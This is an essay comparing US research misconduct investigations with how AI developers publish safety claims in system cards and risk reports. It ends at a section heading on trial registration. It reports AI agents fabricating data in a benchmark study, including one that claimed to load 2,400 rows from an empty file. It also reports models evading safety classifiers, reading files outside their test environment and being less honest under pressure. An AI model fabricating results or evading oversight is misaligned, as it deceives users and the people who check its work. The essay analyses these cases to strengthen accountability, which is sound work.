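# What scientific misconduct investigations teach about checking AI developers' safety claims

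## How misconduct investigations work and what AI developers publish about safety

A research misconduct investigation is the formal procedure a university, hospital or other research institution uses to decide whether one of its researchers has invented, altered or copied results. US federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication (making up data or results), falsification (changing or omitting data, or manipulating materials or processes, so that the research record is inaccurate) or plagiarism, committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Honest mistakes are excluded. The best-known version of the procedure covers biomedical and behavioural research funded by the Public Health Service, the group of federal agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees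 these investigations.

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, also publish findings about their own products. With each major model, the developer releases a document describing what the model can do, what dangers turned up in testing and why the company considers the release acceptable. The developer usually runs most of the tests and keeps the records, so readers depend on its account. Scientists have long depended on each other's accounts of their data in much the same way, and misconduct procedures grew out of cases in which those accounts proved unreliable.

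Until the 1980s, American universities mostly handled misconduct cases privately, if at all. In 1981 a House subcommittee under Al Gore held hearings on fraud in biomedical research, where prominent scientists testified that fraud was rare and that science corrected itself. That same year, colleagues of John Darsee, a cardiology researcher at Harvard, saw him fabricate data. His superiors let him keep working in the laboratory for months, and reviewers later found invented data in papers going back years. In 1985 Congress responded with a law requiring institutions that took Public Health Service money to have a process for reviewing allegations. At the end of the decade, Representative John Dingell held further hearings, the most famous of which concerned a 1986 immunology paper. Thereza Imanishi-Kari, one of the paper's co-authors, denied having falsified data, and an appeals panel cleared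 her in 1996. Congress had written the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) into statute in 1993. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the present regulation, 42 CFR Part 93, in 2005 and rewrote it in 2024.

### From an allegation to federal action

The rewritten version, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), applies to every allegation institutions receive on or after 1 January 2026. ORI gave institutions until 30 April 2026 to submit revised procedures and, in *New guidance documents available*, promised further guidance throughout the year. The rule has force because Public Health Service agencies may release research funds only to an institution with an active "assurance" on file at ORI, a statement certified yearly that the institution has misconduct procedures in writing and follows them. In March 2024, 6,394 institutions held one. The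 rule also covers industrial laboratories that apply for or receive this money. ORI has no authority over work unconnected to Public Health Service funding.

Suppose a postdoctoral researcher tells her university that a colleague's paper on NIH-funded work shows the same microscope image twice under different labels. She is now the complainant and the colleague is the respondent. Her allegation goes to the research integrity officer, who runs the university's misconduct procedure. The officer makes an *assessment*, using only readily available material, of whether the allegation would fit the definition of misconduct if true, whether the rule applies to the work, and whether the claim is credible and specific enough to lead to evidence. The rule normally applies if the work has Public Health Service support and the events happened within the past six years. If the allegation meets all three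 criteria, the officer must open an inquiry. If not, the officer must keep notes detailed enough for ORI to review the decision not to open one.

HHS proposed a deadline for the assessment in 2023. The law firm Ropes & Gray says that an assessment still unfinished after 30 days would have automatically become an inquiry. According to Axios' *HHS updates rules for probing research misconduct* (2024), universities and research institutions said that some of the proposals were overreach, and the department dropped this one. Outsiders are less likely to hear about the assessment than any other stage, and it is the only stage without a fixed deadline, since the officer is only required to act "promptly".

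The university then takes custody of the original records so that nobody can alter or lose them, a step called *sequestration*. Officials collect the notebooks, image files and drafts, inventory them and store them securely. HHS tells institutions to do this before or when they notify the respondent, whenever possible. The university can take copies instead if they have substantially the same value as evidence, which lets other researchers keep using shared equipment such as a microscope. The respondent gets copies or supervised access where appropriate. The university must keep the material for seven years after the case ends.

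The *inquiry* determines whether the allegation may have substance. HHS allows 90 days for it, up from 60. The integrity officer may conduct it alone, though Ropes & Gray describes a committee of perhaps three faculty members without conflicts of interest as the most common arrangement. Nobody can make a finding of misconduct at this stage. The university writes a report and gives the respondent a chance to comment. If it decides there is a reasonable basis for an investigation, it must send the report to ORI and begin the investigation within 30 days of that decision.

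The university builds the full record only in the *investigation*. Its investigators need the right scientific expertise and must have no unresolved conflicts of interest. They examine all the relevant records and interview the respondent, the complainant and anyone else who plausibly has relevant information, including witnesses the respondent names. They must pursue every significant lead, including signs of misconduct in other papers. They record and transcribe each interview. The respondent may not attend the witnesses' interviews but receives the transcripts. Ropes & Gray warns that this may lead a junior scientist to say less, or nothing, about a senior one who can influence her career. HHS lets universities decide case by case whether to black out names in the transcripts.

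The committee then sends the respondent a draft report and the evidence behind it, and the respondent has 30 days to respond. The final report must address the response and recommend, for each allegation, whether to find misconduct, on the civil standard of "more likely than not". Each recommendation needs a detailed rationale, whether it is for or against a finding. A separate institutional deciding official, who may not also be the integrity officer, then makes the decision. HHS allows 180 days from the opening of the investigation to sending the file to ORI, unless ORI grants an extension. A case that uses every time limit in full therefore takes 300 days from the start of the inquiry.

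ORI usually reviews the university's file rather than investigating from scratch, although HHS reserves the right to step in at any time. Under the new rule, ORI receives the complete file, including the assessment notes, the transcripts, the record of any internal appeal and an index of the evidence. Its staff check whether the university's work was fair and timely, and whether it was thorough, objective and competent enough to support the conclusions. They can return the file for correction, obtain more material, run their own analyses and meet the respondent. ORI then closes the case, seeks a settlement or makes its own finding. If it makes no finding, the university's finding still stands under the university's own policy.

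When ORI finds misconduct, it sends the respondent a charge letter with its findings and the actions that HHS proposes. These range from a reprimand, or the correction or retraction of a paper, to supervision of future grants. Separate regulations govern debarment, a ban on receiving government grants or contracts for a set period. The respondent has 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge, who decides from the existing written record whether the findings and proposed actions are reasonable and free of material error. The judge then recommends a ruling to the Assistant Secretary for Health, who may adopt, change or reject it.

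Misconduct proceedings are expensive and rare. HHS estimates that the reporting, record-keeping and disclosure duties will take institutions 221,030 hours a year and cost them about $24.5 million. It assumed 230 cases a year, the most recent annual count, so each case takes about 961 hours and costs about $106,000. Interviews and their transcripts take the most time, at 300 hours a case, and sequestering the records at the outset takes 160. In 2023 institutions reported 124 inquiries and 121 investigations, so more than nine in ten institutions with an assurance had neither.

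### What AI developers publish

The terms used in AI are less settled. A *model card* or *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. In effect, the developer claims that it looked for certain dangers, found a certain level of each, and released the model on that basis. An *evaluation report* is narrower and covers only the methods and results of tests run on a model. The developer or a third-party evaluator (an organisation outside the company) may write it, and the writer may claim nothing beyond the scores.

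A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power write them. The author, normally the developer or operator, starts from a top-level claim ("this system is safe enough to run here"), splits it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so that a critic can see which parts the conclusion depends on most. A *risk report* is a developer's periodic argument about how much risk its models pose. It looks much like a safety case, but its conclusion is open, so the developer can report that the risk has gone up.

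Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, for example, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. Fable is for the general public and Mythos is for vetted users. The card has more than 200 pages, on subjects from cyberattacks to the model's own welfare. Anthropic has since released a successor to the model, which it presented in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

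Anthropic uses two thresholds to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce a known weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. Specialists tried to get dangerous help from the model. Biologists gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights that few experts could provide. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it a 0. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long automated virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model should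 count as past the lower threshold but falls short of the higher one.

A reader can follow this reasoning but cannot redo the analysis. For example, Anthropic had recently updated its version of the test with images. Of two earlier models, Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 against 0.56) and lower on the new one (0.55 against 0.59). The company disclosed the change and considers the differences too small to matter, which is plausible. But to find out why the order flipped, an outsider would need the models' answers and the details of both versions, which the company keeps private.

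Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. It keeps inside the company the test transcripts, the training data, the version of the model without safeguards used for much of the biological testing, and the logs of how its staff use the model. Some conclusions rest almost entirely on this material. Anthropic reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored, and only the company can check what the monitors caught and what they might have missed. It also reports that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research, which is one of its tests for whether the model poses a risk by automating research. When the model's successor came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputed Anthropic's decision that the new model stayed below the threshold. He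 cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. He thinks the company mostly makes good decisions about its thresholds, but makes them by feel, and he wants to know in advance what number would count as crossing one.

Anthropic did include unfavorable findings in the September card. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also reported that the model is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, and that an outside tester had found the model exploiting a flaw to read files beyond its test environment. The results of METR's own tests were consistent with Anthropic's assessment of the model's research abilities.

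A system card covers one release, while a risk report covers all of a company's models at once, and each new card records what has changed since. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the chapter on misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, several of them split into sub-claims, followed by a list of limitations. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to act against instructions without anyone noticing. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes the argument, calls this the most important claim. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that this claim may be wrong. The report covers the company's models as of 15 July. The system card of 1 September already records somewhat stronger covert abilities in the new model and gives Anthropic's reasons for thinking that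 the overall risk had not risen.

Readers outside the company also see less of a risk report than insiders do. In the report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it redacted text that might help people misuse the model or that would expose commercial secrets without enough public benefit. Its internal Stress-Testing Team could read the redacted passages. For the *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic had also shown that report's redacted passages to METR, and had asked both groups whether the redactions were appropriate. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, can request an external review of a risk report. It had not requested one for the August report when Mowshowitz went through that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he advised it to do so next time.

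Outside review can change how much weight a report deserves. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in the February 2026 risk report. One reason was that a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, given its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR could make these criticisms of the report's rigour because Anthropic had set out an argument for it to examine.

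### The argument for comparing the two

The comparison between scientists and AI developers starts with incentives. A scientist with a striking result gains publications, grants and promotion. A developer with a reassuring result can sell its product with fewer restrictions. A model that crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, needs stronger safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that those on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests. The comparison doesn't require anyone to cheat, only that the people who choose the tests, cut-offs and wording have a stake in the outcome. Developers also have an incentive to report dangers, because a danger they play down may later become public and be linked to them.

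The second premise concerns who holds the data, and the two fields are much alike in this respect. Journal readers see figures and tables while the notebooks stay in the laboratory. Similarly, readers of a system card see scores while the transcripts stay in the company. However, a university can now take a researcher's records into custody before the researcher knows of the complaint, whereas an outside evaluator working by agreement with a developer sees only what the developer has agreed to show.

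Peer reviewers of a scientific paper generally trust that the data are real and judge the conclusions drawn from them. AI developers can publish a system card without journal peer review. Anthropic's alignment chapter does, however, include Claude's review of the assessment.

If the premises hold, people who rely on safety claims have a problem that research institutions have worked on for four decades, and it makes sense to ask which of those institutions' tools (early custody of records, a decision-maker separate from the investigator, a written answer from the accused, a complete file for an outside reviewer) would help them. The tools may not transfer well, for two reasons. First, ORI's power depends on grant money, and no funder has similar power over a developer that pays for its own safety tests. Second, most weak safety claims are not dishonest, so a procedure for establishing one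 person's guilt may miss the usual faults, such as a small sample, an outdated test or a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence.

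## Fabrication, falsification, careless practice and honest error

HHS finds research misconduct only if someone committed fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, acted at least recklessly, and departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community. The evidence must meet the civil standard of proof. If any of these requirements is not met, a result does not count as misconduct, however wrong it is.

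### The definitions

HHS defines fabrication as making up results and recording or reporting them. It defines falsification as changing or omitting data, or manipulating how the research is done, so that the research "is not accurately represented in the research record". That record includes raw data, notebooks, grant proposals, progress reports and online content as well as journal articles, so a false figure in a report to a funder can qualify as either. Plagiarism matters less for checking safety claims, because copied results can still be true.

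Omission is the hardest form of falsification to judge. Researchers routinely discard readings, often for good reasons, such as a thermometer breaking halfway through an experiment. Leaving readings out becomes falsification when it misrepresents the research, and honest people can disagree about when that happens.

The test of accepted practices helps settle such disagreements. HHS draws these practices from its own rule, from the agencies that award the money, and from the codes and norms commonly accepted across the "overarching community" of researchers and institutions that apply for and receive Public Health Service awards. Because that community is broad, a laboratory cannot excuse a practice by showing that neighboring laboratories do the same, and a small subfield probably cannot excuse one by showing that all its members do it.

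The 2024 rule also defines the three mental states. A researcher acts intentionally if she aims to carry out the act, and knowingly if she is aware of it. She acts recklessly if she proposes, performs or reviews research, or reports results, "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". Someone who should have seen the risk but did not is therefore careless rather than reckless. Someone who knew of the risk and took sensible precautions that failed is not reckless either, because she was not indifferent to it.

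The definition of acting knowingly is very wide if read literally. A researcher who deletes twenty readings is aware of deleting them, even if she believes the instrument was faulty. She avoids a misconduct finding only because HHS separately excludes honest error and differences of opinion. HHS proposed a definition of honest error in 2023 but dropped it because most commenters thought it unnecessary. Institutions therefore have to recognise honest error case by case and must give due weight to credible evidence of it from the respondent.

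Suppose the university in the earlier example confirms that a paper shows one microscope image twice under different labels. If the author never ran the second experiment and reused the image from the first, she fabricated a result. If she ran it, disliked the outcome and substituted the better image, she falsified one. If she picked the wrong file by mistake, she made an honest error, even if other laboratories wasted years on the paper. Now suppose that two students had warned the senior author that she reused images, and he submitted the paper without looking at the originals. He may have been reckless. A co-author who received no warning and did not check the images was merely careless, and the federal definition of misconduct does not cover carelessness.

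### How common each kind is

Much of what goes wrong in research falls between misconduct and honest error. *Questionable research practices*, typically things like reporting only the analyses that worked, distort results but fall short of misconduct. *Questionable Research Practices* (Fanelli, Voodla and colleagues, 2026) traces the category to a report for the US government, which used it for practices when there was no clear standard or people disagreed about how serious they were. The government later dropped the category from the federal definition of misconduct.

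Even specialists find the category hard to define. Fanelli and colleagues collected 296 survey results on such practices and tried to sort them by whether the researcher omits, adds or changes information. When three of them first sorted a sample without guidance, their agreement was 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement and 0.8 is the usual standard. It rose to 0.65 after some explanation. In the final sorting, researchers admitted to omissions most often. The team suggests that people think it less wrong to leave something out than to state something false. They also point out that some of the most common practices are defensible in the right context, so the most frequent ones may not do the most damage.

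Surveys are the main source of figures on misconduct itself. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, pooled surveys from roughly 1986 to 2005, most of them American. In the seven that asked scientists about themselves, 1.97 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.86 to 4.45) admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once. Up to 33.7 per cent admitted other questionable practices. In the twelve surveys that asked about colleagues, 14.12 per cent of respondents knew of someone who had fabricated, falsified or modified data.

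Scientists probably commit misconduct more often than they admit. When Fanelli kept only the questions that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification", the admission rate fell to 1.06 per cent, so some people who say they "modified" results do not think of it as falsifying them. In one survey at the University of California, San Diego, 4.9 per cent of research trainees said they had modified results, while 81 per cent said they would select, leave out or invent data to get a grant or a publication. Reports about colleagues can overstate the rate of misconduct. Several people may report the same incident, and one study found that 24 per cent of the cases its respondents had observed did not meet the federal definition of misconduct.

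The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity tried to get franker answers. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, invited researchers in every discipline at 22 universities and university medical centres, and 6,813 completed the questionnaire. For the two questions about misconduct, they used a method called *randomised response*. In a simple version, each person tosses a coin in private, answers truthfully on heads and says yes on tails. If a share *p* of the sample has fabricated data, the proportion of yes answers will be about 0.5 + 0.5*p*. With *p* at 4.3 per cent, about 52.15 per cent of people would say yes. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is an admission, but the researchers can estimate *p*. The estimate is less precise than one from direct questions,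 because any chance error in the proportion of yes answers is doubled when they calculate *p*.

Gopalakrishna and colleagues estimated that 4.3 per cent of respondents had fabricated data in the previous three years, 4.2 per cent had falsified it, and 8.3 per cent (interval 6.2 to 10.3) had done one or both. They asked directly about questionable practices, using a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), and counted answers of 5 or more as frequent. By that measure, 51.3 per cent frequently engaged in at least one of eleven practices. The most common were leaving sound negative studies unpublished (17.5 per cent), saying too little about a study's flaws (17 per cent) and supervising junior colleagues too little (15 per cent).

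These numbers call for some caution because the response rate was about 21 per cent at the eight institutions where the researchers could calculate it, and they could not check whether the sample was representative. *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues, 2021) found that only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent admitted fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in a 2018 survey with 7,291 responses. Dutch and Norwegian scientists are unlikely to differ that much in honesty, so much of the gap probably comes from how the surveys asked about misconduct. Estimates also depend on whether surveys measure how many researchers use a practice or how often they use it. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* (Schneider, Allum and colleagues, 2024) found that nine in ten of the researchers surveyed in Denmark and four other countries had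 used at least one questionable practice in recent publications. When the survey asked how often, the rates were on average about three times lower.

Still, formal findings cover very little of the misconduct that scientists admit. Fanelli cites two estimates of government-confirmed fraud in the United States, one in 100,000 scientists and one in 10,000. Even the higher estimate is about 200 times lower than his own figure of 2 per cent. In the Dutch survey, researchers who felt more pressure to publish were more likely to report frequent questionable practices, while those who thought reviewers would catch bad practices were less likely to report fabrication or falsification. These are correlations from a single survey, but if they hold for companies, we might expect more questionable practices from AI developers under commercial pressure, and more fabrication or falsification in system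 cards because they don't go through journal review.

### Llama 4

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high score for one of them, Maverick, on LMArena. This public leaderboard ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. The version of Maverick on the leaderboard was different from the one Meta released for download. Meta's announcement called the leaderboard version an "experimental chat version", but a quick reader could easily have missed this. LMArena updated its policies and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

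When outside testers could not reproduce some of Meta's other results, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the company's work on generative AI, attributed the gaps to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. He also denied that Meta had trained the models on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team "used different models ...", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was leaving to launch his own AI company, as The Decoder reported in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His remark carries weight because he was a senior insider, but it is an accusation that no investigator has tested.

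The federal rule could not apply to this case, because Meta was not using Public Health Service money and HHS limits "research" to biological and related matters, but its definitions are still a useful test. LeCun did not say that anyone made up a score, so his account does not describe fabrication. Whether it describes falsification is harder to decide. A table that presents scores from several variants as the scores of one model can misrepresent what the team tested, even if each number is correct. A drug company would mislead doctors in the same way if it tested one formula for effectiveness and another for side effects, then reported both results under one brand name. However, Meta did attach a label identifying the variant to its leaderboard score, which made that record more accurate.

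The mental state is also hard to establish, because although someone at Meta plainly chose the leaderboard variant on purpose, that does not show that they meant readers to believe the public would get the same model. An investigating committee would find it even harder to establish a significant departure from accepted practice, since LMArena's operators clarified their policy only after the dispute. Based on public information, the leaderboard entry looks more like a questionable practice than misconduct. LeCun's broader allegation might amount to misconduct, but only if Meta's internal records supported it and showed that the reports hid the switching.

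### Contaminated tests and weak comparisons

Two questionable practices in machine learning can affect almost any published score. One is test-set contamination, in which a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. A high score may then show only that the model has memorized the answers. The other is the weak baseline. A company that wants its new model to look good can spend weeks finding the best settings and instructions for it, but only an afternoon doing the same for the rival model it is compared with.

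Some forms of contamination are much more culpable than others. Developers train on enormous collections of web pages, and benchmark questions often end up on the web. Users paste test questions into chatbots, and a company may later train on those conversations. A developer may also train on text from another model whose training data included the test. All of these can happen unintentionally. But a team can also paraphrase the test questions and train on the paraphrases, which gets past a filter that looks only for exact copies. That would be hard to explain as an accident. If the team then reported the score as a fair result, it would meet the definition of falsification, because it would have manipulated the research process and misrepresented the research.

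An outsider who sees only the score cannot tell whether contamination was accidental or deliberate. The evidence is in the training data, filtering code and staff messages, all of which the developer holds. Every large developer knows that web data may contain benchmark questions. A team that checks for copies and reports what it found has made an honest error if it missed some, but a team that knows the risk, checks nothing and presents the score as a clean measurement comes much closer to recklessness. A committee might still not find that team reckless, because HHS defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of misconduct rather than of error, and accidental contamination is not itself falsification.

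In safety testing, the flattering result is often a low score. A developer that wants to show that its model cannot help with a biological weapon can get that result by giving the model too few attempts, poor tools or clumsy instructions, or by testing a version that refuses to answer. Training on the published test questions (contamination) can make a model look safer on tests of honesty or refusal. Human baselines can mislead in either direction. In Anthropic's September system card, for example, the model far outscored human experts on virology questions with images. If those experts had rushed, the comparison would exaggerate the danger.

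Most of these choices would count as questionable practices at worst. A developer can have good reasons to stop after ten attempts or use last year's instructions. The small staff survey that METR criticised in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is similar. A small sample is weak evidence, but using one isn't falsification if the report states the sample size.

### When an AI agent makes up the data

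Researchers now hand whole studies to *AI agents*, programs in which a language model plans the work, runs code, reads files and writes the report. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) tested what such agents do when they cannot finish a task honestly, using 33 research tasks designed to tempt them into misconduct. One task supplied a data file containing only column headings, so the right response was to stop and explain. Yang and colleagues gave each task to seven models in the same simple set-up, for 231 runs in total, and compared the reports and logs with checklists they had written in advance.

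They found problems in 34.2 per cent of the runs, including work they labelled "flawed", meaning poorly done but not misconduct. They classed 36 runs, or 15.6 per cent, as outright misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one such failure in its 33 tasks, GPT-5.2 had two and Kimi 2.5 Pro had twelve. In its failed run, Claude received the empty file, which should have held sensor readings from industrial machines. It wrote that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that did not appear in the file.

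These rates do not apply to ordinary research, because Yang and colleagues designed the tasks as traps. They also wrote only three tasks for each type of problem, did the labelling themselves and did not measure how well they agreed. In repeated runs of the missing-data tasks, the agents completed the report with synthetic data in 36 of 63 runs (57.1 per cent). This does not support the paper's statement, made at one point, that every model invented data in all three of those tasks.

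The original instructions forbade the agents to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. When Yang and colleagues removed these prohibitions, the agents used synthetic data almost as often as before, in 55.6 per cent of runs, but undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6 per cent of runs to 3.2 per cent.

Disclosure makes a large difference under the federal definitions. Scientists routinely use simulated data for legitimate purposes, and invented numbers clearly labeled as a simulation don't deceive anyone. The same numbers are fabricated if a report presents them as readings from real sensors, whoever or whatever produced them. A disclaimer is not always enough, though. In the study, agents often mentioned a limitation in a separate section but left the main findings and recommendations unchanged.

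So the act of fabrication can occur, but it is much less clear whether anyone had the required mental state. HHS defines a respondent as an individual, and nothing in its definitions suggests that this includes software. An institution could not make a finding against the agent, and a finding would achieve little because an agent has no grants to lose.

Whether an agent can act "knowingly" still matters, because it affects how much its developer and user should expect of it. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, gave eight models 1,080 requests for help with research misconduct. The models correctly answered yes 92 per cent of the time when asked whether helping would be misconduct, but they often helped when simply given the requests. They complied with 66 per cent of the most disguised requests that they had identified as misconduct. They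 also wrongly called about one in four harmless requests misconduct.

The researchers asked the two questions separately and warn that the first answer does not reveal what a model represents internally while it carries out a request. The logs in Yang and colleagues' study provide evidence from closer to the time of the act. Kimi, for example, noted a sudden jump in a series of flame-speed measurements, then presented it as a discovery about combustion without considering that the measurement might be wrong. An investigator would treat such a note from a human scientist as evidence of awareness. A model's note supports the weaker claim that the relevant information was available in the run. That is still useful, because a developer can train models to stop at that point and a user can search the logs for such notes.

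Whether the people using an agent were reckless depends on what they knew about the risk and how they responded to it. Suppose an employee at an AI company has an agent run a set of biological-risk tests overnight. One test crashes, the agent makes up a plausible score, and she copies it into the system card. If she had no idea that agents do this, she was careless but not reckless under the definition. Because the definition requires a *known* risk, it favors people who are ignorant of the problem, although ignorance becomes harder to plead as studies like these accumulate. If she knew about the problem and checked a sample of the logs but missed this one, she was not indifferent to the risk. If she knew and checked nothing because the release was due that morning, she fits the definition fairly well.

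A serious objection to calling even the last case reckless is that every laboratory head knows some scientists fabricate data, yet nobody thinks it reckless to trust a colleague's notebook. Gopalakrishna and colleagues list insufficient supervision as a questionable practice, not as misconduct. When HHS was revising its rule, several commenters asked for examples that would distinguish careless from reckless supervision. The department tied the definition more closely to research and to the risk of misconduct, but gave no examples in its published reply.

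The comparison with a trusted colleague has limits. A supervisor usually has years of experience with a colleague and would find it awkward and slow to recheck everything. An agent may have no such record on the task at hand, its log can show each step, and opening a file to see whether it contains any data takes a minute. Having another model read the report would not be enough. Yang and colleagues tried automated scoring with a checklist for each task, and accuracy stayed below 85 per cent even when the scoring model had the full log. A supervisor who knows the risk and skips a one-minute check has a poor defence. Someone who knows the risk and instructs an agent never to report failure has an even weaker one. In a large company, these may be different people, each of whom may have known only part of what happened.

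### Norms that do not exist yet

The test of accepted practices is the hardest to apply to AI because it presupposes a community that broadly agrees on how to do the work. AI developers do share some norms, and nobody defends inventing a score, or secretly training a model on a test and reporting the result as clean. But they have not agreed on how many attempts a model should get at a dangerous task, how hard they should try to bring out its abilities, which version they should test, or whether they may revise a threshold after seeing the results. Without agreement on these questions, an investigator cannot identify a significant departure from accepted practice, and the respondent can fairly say that she had no standard to follow.

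It isn't obvious who the relevant community would be, either. University researchers, companies, government institutes and leaderboard operators all run evaluations, but for different purposes. A company may have good commercial reasons to train its model on material that resembles a popular test, since customers may want the skills it covers. The problem is presenting the resulting score as a scientific measurement of general ability. Judging companies by their own habits would make almost any common practice acceptable, but if they are judged by academic norms, they can reply that they never agreed to them.

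One answer is to write the norms first and enforce them later. The federal rule already allows this. HHS counts practices established by its funding agencies as accepted practices, so an agency can set a requirement without waiting for scientists to agree, and then hold the researchers it funds to that requirement. In AI, a regulator, a large customer or a leaderboard could do the same for the developers that depend on it, taking some of the wording from reporting standards such as STREAM. LMArena did this on a small scale when it changed its policy after the Llama 4 dispute, so a developer that repeated Meta's choice today would have a weaker excuse.

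Written norms may even help with agents. In Yang and colleagues' study, the seven models had no problems on the tasks that tempted them to peek at test data or to report only favourable metrics. Yang and colleagues think that models have learned these explicit rules of data science, but that nobody has properly trained them to stop when the data are missing. The study had only 21 runs for each type of problem, so this evidence is only suggestive.

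The approach has weaknesses. A rule written too early can lock in a bad test, and AI tests go out of date quickly. Most people with the expertise to write the rules work for the companies that would have to follow them. HHS applies its new rule according to the date of the allegation, so a university can judge work from 2021 by a definition of recklessness published in 2024. It would be fairer to apply future AI norms only to work done after they take effect.

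Before testing a model, a developer can write down which version it will use, how many attempts the model will get and what score would count as dangerous. An outsider with access to the plan can then compare it with the report. Developers can do this without an industry-wide agreement on how to test models.

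## Selective reporting of results

Researchers and companies often publish the results they like and leave out the rest. This practice, called *selective reporting*, can occur even in a paper where every sentence is accurate. An outsider can compare a plan with a report only if someone has kept the plan and the report covers every test in it.

Leaving results out probably does more total harm than making them up, although a single invented trial can hurt a great many patients. Omission is far more common. In the Dutch survey, about four times as many researchers frequently left sound negative studies unpublished as had recently fabricated data. It is also harder to catch. Readers who doubt a published result can ask for the raw data or repeat the experiment, but they can't question a result they have never heard of, and the published results will survive a check because they are real. Omissions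 also tend to skew the evidence in the same direction. If a hundred laboratories each drop their failures, a reviewer who pools the published studies gets a wrong answer that looks very precise.

Institutions seldom punish omission as misconduct. A researcher who leaves an entire study unpublished has put nothing inaccurate into the research record, so the HHS definition of falsification hardly fits. She can usually offer a respectable reason, such as a small sample or a journal's lack of interest, and a committee would have to establish that she really withheld the study because of its result. The committee would also struggle to call this a significant departure from accepted practice when many of her colleagues admit to doing it.

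### What the FDA knew about antidepressants

The clearest evidence on the extent of selective reporting comes from drug trials, because regulators see results that journal readers do not. Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in seeking a drug's approval, so the agency also learns of the trials that fail.

In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files to check the published literature on antidepressants. They identified 74 placebo-controlled trials of 12 drugs, then searched for matching journal articles and contacted the companies. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of such cases, gives the figures behind this table:

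| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

In journals, 48 of 51 antidepressant trials appeared successful, or 94 per cent, but the FDA counted only 38 successes in 74 trials, or 51 per cent. The published articles also made the drugs look 32 per cent more effective overall than the FDA's data did. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that 3,449 of the 12,564 patients were in trials that were never published.

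Missing trials account for only part of the gap. Every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) reached a journal, yet the drug's effect was still 10 per cent smaller in the FDA's data than in the published articles, because some articles reported only certain analyses. For nefazodone the difference was 41 per cent. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reports these figures, also includes funnel plots of the published results, a standard check for suspiciously good results in small trials. The plots looked normal, so even a careful reader could have learned little about the bias from the journals alone.

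A later analysis, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, added 31 trials of newer drugs, for a total of 105. Articles on ten trials that the FDA considered negative or questionable reported positive results, because they left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a lesser one. Articles on five more trials reported a negative result in the main text but described the treatment as effective in the abstract. The analysts could identify the ten only because they had the FDA's reviews. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared newer antidepressants with older ones and found that the bias had shrunk but not disappeared.

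### Registration, and why it often fails

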